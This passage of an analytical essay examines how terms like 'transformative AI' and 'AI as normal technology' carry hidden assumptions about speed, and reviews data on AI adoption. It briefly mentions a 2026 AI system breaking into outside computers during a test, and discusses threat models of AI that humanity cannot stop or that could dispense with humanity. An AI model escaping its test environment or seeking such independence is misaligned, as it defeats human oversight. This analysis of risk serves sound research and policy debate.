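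Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we can choose" to keep AI a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. That is plausible if humanity acts together, as it does in Critch and Krueger's test for "unstoppable", but a single company that keeps human operators may lose its customers if they add 5% to its costs. Society could therefore come to depend on AI that humanity could have stopped by acting together. Critch and Krueger mention, but set aside, an extreme case in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point and never does. The AI in that case might never meet their definition of an unsurvivable system, even though humanity goes extinct.

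Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation as the answer to this problem. A rule that every power company must keep some human operators would remove the advantage of dismissing them. They point out that competition once led steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies to neglect safety, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of neglecting it. This is a good answer if regulators recognise the danger early enough, and slow diffusion gives them more time to do so.

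But slow diffusion doesn't guarantee that they will use the time. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of concluding that AI is normal technology just because its effects arrive gradually. This is a little unfair, because they give separate arguments for human control, but those arguments have to succeed without relying on the evidence about speed.

### What each definition assumes

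| Definition | Assumption about speed | Assumption about human agency |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels | None | Once the change has happened, nobody could practically reverse it, though people might have prevented it |
| Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI | None | Even a unanimous humanity could not stop the change, though it might redirect it |
| Amodei's powerful AI | The AI works much faster than people, but its effects may take longer | People have supplied the computers and the access, or the AI can obtain them |

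Both impact-based definitions in the table pass the entailment test, since a slow change can satisfy either of them. Expecting AI to take forty years to spread is no reason to reject the term "prepotent AI". Someone who expects this can still doubt that a particular system is prepotent. To settle that, they would need to know how many people could run the grid without the system, as well as its test scores.

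## Where the assumption of speed sits in the risk argument

Since neither "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense nor "prepotent AI" implies fast adoption, any assumption about speed must enter through the arguments that use these terms. A common argument about risk goes roughly like this, with 2035 as an arbitrary date:

1. A laboratory will probably develop transformative AI by 2035.
2. Transformative AI, by definition, changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.
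3. Change on that scale outruns the institutions that would keep it safe, such as regulators and courts.
4. Therefore the world will face grave risk around 2035.

Few people state the argument this explicitly, but many shorter arguments seem to rely on something like it. The year 2035 is the date by which somebody will have the system, and the definition concerns only how large the effects will eventually be. But "outruns" compares how fast society will change with how fast institutions can respond, and we can't infer either speed from the date or the definition.

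### What the argument leaves out

If we replace "transformative AI" with Karnofsky's rough definition, the argument starts from the claim that by 2035 a laboratory will probably develop AI that will at some point bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. That could be true even if the change happened between 2060 and 2100 and hardly anyone noticed anything unusual in 2035.

The argument also requires that the dangerous part of the change come within a few years of the AI's development, and that institutions take longer than that to adapt. These are separate premises. If governments banned the AI until 2070 and then let everyone use it at once, the change might overwhelm institutions, but not around 2035.

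Institutions can also fail to keep up with a slow change, as the critics' own example of the steamboat industry shows. Robert Fulton began a commercial steamboat service in 1807, at a time when no economy was growing at anything like 30% a year. The US Congress didn't pass an effective inspection law until 1852, after exploding boilers had killed a great many passengers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the premise about institutions. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that regulation might be harder if people adopt AI so rapidly that regulators cannot intervene in time. As of April 2025, they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they recommended tracking the adoption rate. But they call the slow pace of regulation a problem (the "pacing problem") even if diffusion never speeds up.

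Someone who expects slow diffusion can therefore agree that AI will outrun institutions and still reject the conclusion about 2035. They can also ask what "grave" means. People died because nineteenth-century institutions were late to adapt, but those institutions did eventually catch up. If the argument is about human extinction or a permanent loss of control, anyone making it also has to explain why institutions would not get a second chance.

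### When the argument begs the question

Suppose a critic asks why AI would change society faster than institutions can adapt, and the person making the argument answers that this is what "transformative" means. Because speed is now part of the definition, she is now claiming that by 2035 a laboratory will develop AI that changes the world too fast for institutions to keep up. Test scores and estimates of computing power do not support that claim. A critic who doubts the conclusion would have no reason to accept this premise, so the argument begs the question.

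She might instead equivocate, using the term in Karnofsky's sense when she defends the date and in the faster sense when she talks about institutions. Each of her premises might then be true in one sense, but together they don't support the conclusion.

The argument doesn't beg the question if its proponent gives separate reasons for the speed. Amodei does this when he argues that powerful AI will find ways around obstacles and have radical effects within five to ten years. He may be wrong, but he doesn't derive the speed from a definition.

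Published arguments are often less explicit than Amodei's. In *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2026) writes that people might soon be able to build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor. He thinks this would start a process of recursive self-improvement that would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". "Soon" applies to building the system, but Clark goes from self-improvement to a transformed economy without a step in which firms and governments start to use the improved systems, so a reader can easily assume that the transformation will come soon too. The argument is missing a premise, but it is not circular, because Clark names a cause of the transformation. It would become circular if he defended the missing premise by saying that self-improving AI is transformative by definition.

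The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes an argument that includes a reason to expect rapid progress. He writes that people who expect superintelligence think a model will build a better model, which will build a better one again. If they are right, AI "could rapidly develop terrifying capabilities that strain our economy, our laws" and even systems of government. A critic can dispute this on empirical grounds by asking whether automated research would really go so fast.

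But this argument is about rapid growth in capabilities, so it still needs a step from those capabilities to strained laws. Capabilities may strain laws quickly through cyberattacks but slowly through changes in employment. Thompson himself notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, economic growth was average and employment was still rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, such as radiology.

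### When a definition does legitimate work

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. This joint statement contains an argument that does rely on a definition. It uses "strong AGI" to mean something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

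The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Until then, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. When AI automates part of AI research, some other part will hold the research back, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. Strong AGI would change this because it would "by definition match or exceed top humans at reliability, learning, adapting, and generalizing", so it would also be better than people at switching to the new tasks.

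This is a fair use of a definition. It spells out an ability that the term already includes, which answers the objection that displaced workers have always found something else to do. It doesn't establish how quickly employers would replace anyone, so the signatories add the condition that things would not be normal if somebody developed *and deployed* strong AGI within the next decade. Leaving out "and deployed" would again mean inferring an effect from the date of a capability.

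Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have pushed back their median dates for strong AGI since April 2025. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. These dates are for developing the system, so anyone who cites them as dates for an upheaval needs a further argument about how soon the upheaval would follow.

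### A term for setting priorities

People who defend the term "transformative AI" can reply that Karnofsky meant it for setting a funder's priorities, not for supporting an argument about 2035. By his measure of importance, a change that deeply affects many people in 2090 counts as much as one that does so in 2040. The funder's argument depends on the size of the effect and some reason to think that early work would help. For example, if researchers need twenty years to learn how to keep AI under control, slow diffusion is no reason to delay that work.

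This is a good defence of the definition, but funders also have to decide how urgent a problem is. Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on AI safety now, or invest it at 5% above inflation and spend about $26.5 million in twenty years. If people will make the crucial decisions about AI in the 2050s, waiting might pay for more than twice as much research, by people who know much more about the systems. But the money will arrive too late if they make those decisions in the 2030s. The size of AI's impact alone therefore justifies putting it on the list of priorities, but not ahead of everything else this year.

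### The same charge against the slow-diffusion view

Defenders of impact-based definitions can also turn the charge against their critics. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects increases in AI's capability to its impact on society, and that both the benefits and the risks come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They argue that people therefore have many opportunities to influence the outcome and "don't have to fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop.

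Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis a very weak claim, and they think it is "almost tautological" to the many readers who already share this picture of how technology affects society. They consider it worth stating because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it, and because two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

But a tautology is true whatever happens, so it can't be a reason to worry less. If the thesis is nearly tautological, the advice about capabilities must rest on some other premise. Narayanan and Kapoor might have hidden that premise in their vocabulary, just as critics suspect others of hiding an assumption of speed in the word "transformative".

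The assumption of speed most likely sits in the word "deployed". In a broad sense, a company has deployed a system as soon as its own staff use it. The claim that the risks come from deployment is then almost trivially true, since a program that nobody runs can do very little. But this is not reassuring, because staff can start using a system minutes after training ends, without any firm having to reorganise.

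In the narrow sense, deploying a system means releasing it to customers. The claim that risks come only from release is more reassuring but not obvious, and it has exceptions. A thief might copy an unreleased model, or the developer might secretly use it to build a more dangerous one. A system might also break into outside computers during a test, as happened in 2026. The thesis seems tautological only in the broad sense of deployment, but Narayanan and Kapoor's advice depends on the narrow one.

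They were more careful in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they wrote that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment. The essay also mentions the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, as a shock that society should prepare for. It explicitly excludes military AI, which involves classified capabilities. The guide's one-sentence version omits all three qualifications.

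Narayanan told Mounk in the Persuasion interview that many bottlenecks separate AI's capabilities from its impacts, "both good and bad", especially if people want to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. The need to integrate AI explains a delay in the good effects much better than a delay in the bad ones. An insurer that wants to profit from AI needs trained staff and new procedures, but someone who wants to wreck the insurer's computers does not.

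### AGI as a property of a system and its environment

The term "AGI" raises a similar problem. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI of any kind, including strong AGI, a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't expect a laboratory to produce strong AGI by making language models larger, for instance. They think developers would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

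In 2031, a company might have an AI system that can do everything its own engineers and managers do, but that nobody outside the company has used. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that this isn't strong AGI because the system has not yet proved itself in a wider environment. That would rule out AGI before release by definition, without making people outside the company any safer.

They could instead predict that no such system will exist, because AI can learn these skills only through practice in real organisations, as Narayanan argued in his Asterisk debate with Cotra. This prediction doesn't assume its conclusion, since a company could prove it wrong by building the system.

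The prediction also fits better with their distinction between capability, which belongs to the system, and power, which depends on its environment. The joint statement defines strong AGI mostly by listing capabilities, such as learning and adapting. Under that distinction, a system could have these capabilities while isolated from the outside world. Their case against AGI in the laboratory must therefore depend on what AI needs to learn.

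### What would count as failure

Events could prove Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the slow-diffusion view wrong, so it is not a tautology. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, which means by about the end of 2035. They also expect that for at least the next fifty years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI, and this could turn out to be false too.

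Narayanan and Kapoor don't count high test scores as evidence against their view. All the signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading companies cited in their reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this result without changing their minds because they think such tests measure real work poorly. In the guide, they apply the same rule to evidence in their favour. They called it strange that interest in their essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

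The condition for failure is still partly ambiguous. If a company developed strong AGI in 2031 and used it only for its own research, people could disagree about whether the company had "deployed" it. The words "and/or is no longer useful" are also ambiguous, because a framework that stops being useful in 2031 might have been correct until then.

Narayanan has also weakened his claim about self-improvement. After the release of GPT-5, he told O'Reilly that he did not think recursive self-improvement would be an exception to the usual patterns of diffusion. By his July 2026 keynote, he was treating it as a possible exception. The earlier claim is riskier and more informative, because the later one is compatible with AI either following those patterns or breaking them.

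But he also gives reasons in the keynote to doubt that self-improvement would be enough. A company that claims to have achieved it might only have automated the search for small improvements to a model's design, which is very different from replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI. And AI that was good at research would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. These arguments are about how research works, so they would support the slow-diffusion view whether or not anyone called AI "normal".

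The word "normal" can mislead people in the same way as "transformative", because a reader who takes it as a description of the system itself might conclude that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI arrived gradually, although they consider that endpoint too distant to plan for. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that AI able to make most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple would hardly be normal, even if it took decades to arrive. The objection shows how much the label depends on how AI spreads.

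Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how people should treat it. If a company lost control of its AI in 2032, they could say that the company had ignored their advice, and the advice might still have been good. But someone estimating how likely such a loss of control is can use only the prediction.

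### Whether their vocabulary excludes fast harm

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could cause harm quickly. In their essay on AGI in AI as Normal Technology, they say that recursive self-improvement might cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. In the joint statement, they agree that rapid, secret improvements in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should let current AI systems control data centres or technology companies. Following that advice requires developers to take precautions before they release anything.

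The guide's sentence about deployment is therefore a misleading summary of what they believe. Read narrowly, it excludes harm before release, which they take seriously elsewhere. Their agreement about secret progress is also hard to reconcile with their advice not to worry as much about the speed of development. If the public learns what a system can do only when it is released, faster development leaves less time to prepare.

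AI as Normal Technology's best answer is in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 response to Thompson, who accepts its view of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI as Normal Technology relies on slow diffusion in its argument about jobs, but its argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability (the offence-defence balance) and on how well society can build resilience. The response says that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption".

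This answers the charge of begging the question, at least for misuse, because they no longer use slow diffusion as a reason to expect safety. They have to show instead that defenders will gain enough from AI, and they offer evidence that critics can check, such as Google's use of language models to find security flaws in open-source software.

But the answer also makes slow diffusion seem less comforting, because attackers can skip organisational adoption and most defenders can't. Suppose a new AI model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. A criminal group uses the model to write an attack within a week, and the software's supplier uses it to write a repair just as quickly. If the hospitals take six months to install the repair, they remain exposed for nearly six months, even though both sides had equally good AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incentives for defenders to adopt AI,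 which would help. But if the criminals had stolen the model before its release, the supplier would not have had it.

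## How fast AI is being adopted

How long hospitals take to install a software repair is a factual question that no definition can answer. The same is true of the broader lag between a new AI capability and its large effects. The available figures are easiest to understand in the order in which a technology takes effect: people get access to it, start using it, and then use it more, but output doesn't grow much until organisations have changed.

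### Why factories took decades to electrify

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half (David, 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). Devine (1983) put their share at about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one, and thought this was perhaps the fastest and most complete change in how industry used energy.

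David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factory owners were slow to switch to electricity because their steam- or water-powered plants often still worked, and replacing them would have lost money. Many owners instead added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts and belts. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Machines could then be arranged in the order that materials moved through the factory, and the building could be lighter because it no longer had to support the shafts. This usually required a new factory, and owners built these in large numbers only in the 1920s, when electricity from central power stations had become cheap and conditions for investment were good.

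American manufacturing output grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, relative to the capital and labour that went into it. For about three decades before then, it had grown by less than 1% a year. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". An economist who looked for their effect in 1910 would have found very little, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that it would always be small. The surge also shows that a technology can spread slowly for decades and then raise productivity rather suddenly.

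Electricity was only one cause of the surge. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages, relative to prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers then had more reason to get the most out of each worker. Changes in regulation also helped by freeing power companies from control by individual towns. A forecaster in 1900 could hardly have predicted these changes from the design of the dynamo.

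David warned in 1989 against taking the comparison between dynamos and computers too literally. One difference with AI is that people can start using a chatbot without replacing a building.

### Who has access

ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI figures in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A weekly user may have asked only one question that week. OpenAI reported just over 100 million paying users in December, including those whose employers pay, which is about one-twelfth of the September total.

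Growth has been uneven. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 lists in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Growing from 800 million to 1 billion took ten months, and adding another 200 million took only about two. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, notes that OpenAI had aimed to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025.

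People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than other well-known services. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call this perhaps the most misleading argument of all. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until people's friends had joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Threads, a social network, grew about as fast as ChatGPT but then disappointed. Above all, two months is too short for people to change how they work.

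They also pointed out that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious early users had tried it, and that it took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. That was true, but the number of users then quadrupled in fourteen months. Their objection that the chart measures the wrong thing has held up better than their point about the slowdown.

Some of the recent growth requires almost no change in how people live or work. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*, an interview for the newsletter Big Technology, that people first used ChatGPT mainly for help with writing and coding. In the past year, he said, they have increasingly asked it the kinds of questions they used to type into a search engine.

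### How many firms use it

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses out of a group of 1.2 million, so each business receives the survey once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

Until November 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then, it has asked whether they use AI in any of their "business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Most of that increase probably came from the new question, so joining the two series would likely overstate how fast adoption grew.

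Under the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose steadily from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau then changed the wording again, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. In the survey covering the second half of October, 25.0% of firms said they used AI.

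We can compare this with electricity by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve we used for the fast and slow worlds. If growth continues as it did between November 2025 and October 2026, half of American firms will use AI by about the end of 2028, and adoption will take about nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. David's figures for electric motors imply that the same rise took about thirty years, so AI would be spreading more than three times as fast.

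But the comparison favours AI, because David measured how much of a factory's power came from electric motors, whereas the Census Bureau counts any firm that has used AI in the past two weeks. By that standard, a steam-powered factory with one electric motor would have counted as electrified. Less than a year of data is also a weak basis for a forecast. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects slower growth. It projects that about 45% of firms in its member countries will use AI by 2030, up from 20.3% in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

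Other counts range from 18% to nearly 90%, largely because they cover different groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives one figure that counts every firm equally and another that weights firms by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, includes a survey of individuals. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments by customers of Ramp, a company-card provider, who may be unusually keen on new software. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended the bank's own programme for small businesses. *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026),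 by the software company Fullstory, cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

| Whom the figure covers | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, counted equally | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US individuals, for generative AI at work | November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
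| Ramp's business customers, if they pay for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Small businesses from Goldman Sachs's programme | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents | 2026 | Nearly 90% | Fullstory |

Firms have predicted their own AI use quite well, at least a few months ahead. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and the actual share by the end of June was in line with that. In the working paper's survey, firms' expectations implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the actual share in July 2026 was just under that. More recently, firms have been a little too cautious. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees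 Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers surveys up to early May. In those surveys, never more than 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but by early October nearly 25% were.

### How much people use it

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking evidence that deployment is not the same as diffusion is the low use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added these models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan told O'Reilly, based on figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used them each day.

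OpenAI narrowed this gap with one release. GPT-5 came with a switcher that chooses a model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the use of reasoning models then rose dramatically. Users may simply not have known which model to choose, and they did not have to learn new skills or reorganise their work first. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call the switcher an example of the product development their theory requires. But it took about a year, so it is poor evidence for a lag of decades.

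More recently, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) reported that business users were shifting to its more capable models. Per active business user, weekly requests to large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between April and November, while weekly requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. The share of requests that went to large reasoning models therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

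People have spent only a modest amount of time using AI. Narayanan's slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The study dates from August 2024, a long time ago for AI, but Yotzov and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026. More than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week.

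The hours people spend using AI will become a worse measure of adoption as firms rely more on agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A manager might spend five minutes giving an agent a task that takes all night.

### What has changed in firms and in output

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure stayed at 22% at smaller organisations. Only 37% of all respondents reported any positive effect on earnings from AI. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

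Goldman Sachs also found that small businesses often use AI without reorganising around it. Only 18% of the AI users in its survey had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. But they were using it for more serious work than before. The share using AI for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell.

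Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. Executives may miss small gains, but they would presumably notice gains as large as those electric motors brought to factories in the 1920s.

One would expect AI to have had its largest effect so far in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Narayanan's estimate that writing code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's job helps explain the difference. Suppose a project takes 90 days, including 30 days of coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), coding takes about 11 days and the whole project about 71, so engineers can finish roughly 27% more projects in the same time. This is close to 30%, although the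 match may be partly luck because coding activity is not the same as speed.

By the same calculation, if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days, and output would rise by only 50%. To raise output further, AI would have to speed up the other two thirds of the job.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who contributed to *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong users. Some of their main evidence for slow diffusion comes from tools such as the sepsis predictor and the formulas that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander calls this a relic of the 2010s. To adopt such a tool then, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computers and train its doctors. Now a doctor can type a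 treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone.

Alexander therefore expects the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful ones, to determine how fast AI spreads. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He also doubts that fear of mistakes will slow adoption for long. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and its owners briefly took it down, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

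Narayanan and Kapoor are not impressed by figures on how many doctors use AI. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible, since even unreliable AI can help find errors, and they stress that the doctor still makes the decision. Alexander says he and his colleagues do much the same when they ask AI to look for problems in a treatment plan, which he considers a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score. The two sides agree about what these doctors are doing, but disagree about how many do it and whether it shows that institutions have lost their power to slow AI down.

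The American surveys give Alexander's claim about informal use some support. About 32% of employees worked at firms that reported using AI, but about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI at work. Even if everyone at those firms used it, some users must have worked at organisations that did not report it. The surveys cover different people and ask different questions, so the gap may not be exactly nine points, but firms may well underreport their staff's use of AI.

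Alexander also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed shopping. He mentions media reports that the Trump administration may have used a chatbot to work out its 2025 tariffs. The administration denies this, but if it did use one, a single short session affected world trade.

This argument is stronger for influence than for growth. One official using a chatbot can change a policy in an afternoon, but the economy will not grow by 30% a year until very many firms produce far more than they do now. Growth therefore depends on the firms that adopt AI slowly as well as those that adopt it quickly, especially if the slow firms supply things that the fast ones need.

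### Whether better AI will spread faster

Most of these figures describe the AI systems of 2024 to 2026. They can't show how quickly firms would adopt a system that could do most of their employees' work, because nobody has offered them one. Alexander argues that such a system would spread faster because it would remove obstacles to its own adoption. He says AI is already easy to fit into many jobs because people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal. He adds that more capable AI could help factory owners refit their factories, and that superintelligent AI could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they think many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system.

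The history of electricity suggests that each side is right about some of the obstacles. Factory owners needed decades of experiments to learn how to arrange an electric factory, and a sufficiently capable AI could give its users that kind of knowledge on the first day. But scrapping a steam plant with twenty years of use left would still have been unprofitable. Expensive equipment, long contracts and slow legislatures could delay AI in the same way. New firms without old equipment could avoid some of this delay, but they would still have to win customers from existing firms.

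There is already some evidence that AI removes obstacles. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. These firms no longer had to wait for a supplier. But Fullstory found that 80% of surveyed professionals who manage websites and apps spent more time reviewing AI's work. Some of the time AI saves on making things therefore goes into checking them, at least until people trust it enough to check less.

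If better AI spreads faster, use should also grow most where AI has improved most. OpenAI tested this across 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing. The more a new model improved on tests of a department's work, the more that department's use of OpenAI's most advanced models tended to grow. But the correlation was weak (0.34), and with only 19 types of department, it could easily have arisen by chance.

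Firms' use of AI sped up in 2026. The share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks, when OpenAI released three new families of models. Better models may have caused the speed-up. But adoption that follows an S-shaped curve accelerates until the halfway point, so some of the speed-up would probably have happened without them.

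Business leaders expect AI to have larger effects than they have seen so far, but still small ones. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% in total over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%. Firms' record of predicting their own use of AI is a reason to take these forecasts seriously. But a firm can predict whether it will buy a product more easily than what the product will do, and most executives were probably imagining a better assistant, not a system that could replace their staff.

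## Risk arguments restated for a gradual transformation

Nobody yet knows how quickly firms would adopt AI that could do most of their employees' work, so an argument about risk is more useful if it holds at more than one speed. The argument about 2035 packed several claims into the single term "transformative AI". Anyone who wants to do without the term needs four premises instead:

1. Capability: by some date, AI will be able to do a particular dangerous thing.
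2. Access: certain people or organisations will be able to use that AI.
3. Authority: they will give it the permissions and equipment it needs, or it will get these without permission.
4. Response: whoever could prevent or undo the harm will take longer to act than the harm takes to become serious.

The story about the electricity grid has four premises. AI will be able to run a grid by 2030, power companies will be able to buy it, they will let it work without human operators, and governments will not require trained operators until most of those operators have retired. A critic who expects power companies to move slowly can say how much later he thinks they will let AI work without operators. The conclusion may still hold, since the story already takes forty years.

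The worry that criminals could attack hospitals with AI depends on the same four premises. However, a single gang is enough to satisfy the second, and the gang needs nobody's permission to satisfy the third. How quickly ordinary organisations adopt AI affects only the fourth.

Two people can use the premises to find out which one they disagree about, without giving any of them a probability. If they did give 80% to the first and 50% to each of the others, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion would have a probability of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures have little basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

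### Milestones that could replace the term

The capability premise has to specify a particular ability and a way to tell when AI has it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" no longer helps with this. She compares it to a cloud, which is useful to point at from a distance but not from inside. AI's abilities are so uneven that it may satisfy one definition of AGI long before another. By early 2026, some serious people had announced that AGI existed, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

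Toner advises people who expect AGI to change everything to say which milestone they mean and why it would matter. She offers four milestones, but most of them need a further premise to support any conclusion about society.

| Toner's milestone | What she thinks it could lead to | What an argument would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with no human researchers | An intelligence explosion | Evidence that nothing else holds the research back |
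| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, irrecoverable job loss | Evidence that employers will adopt it |
| Self-sufficient AI, which needs people for nothing | AI that could dispense with humanity | Evidence that it might do so and that people could not stop it |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | A radical change in how people should treat AI | Nothing about adoption, since the duty would begin when the AI existed |

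Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast used a growth-rate definition, develops the idea of self-sufficiency further in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She counts a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This would require robots, mines, chip factories and power stations as well as software. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten.

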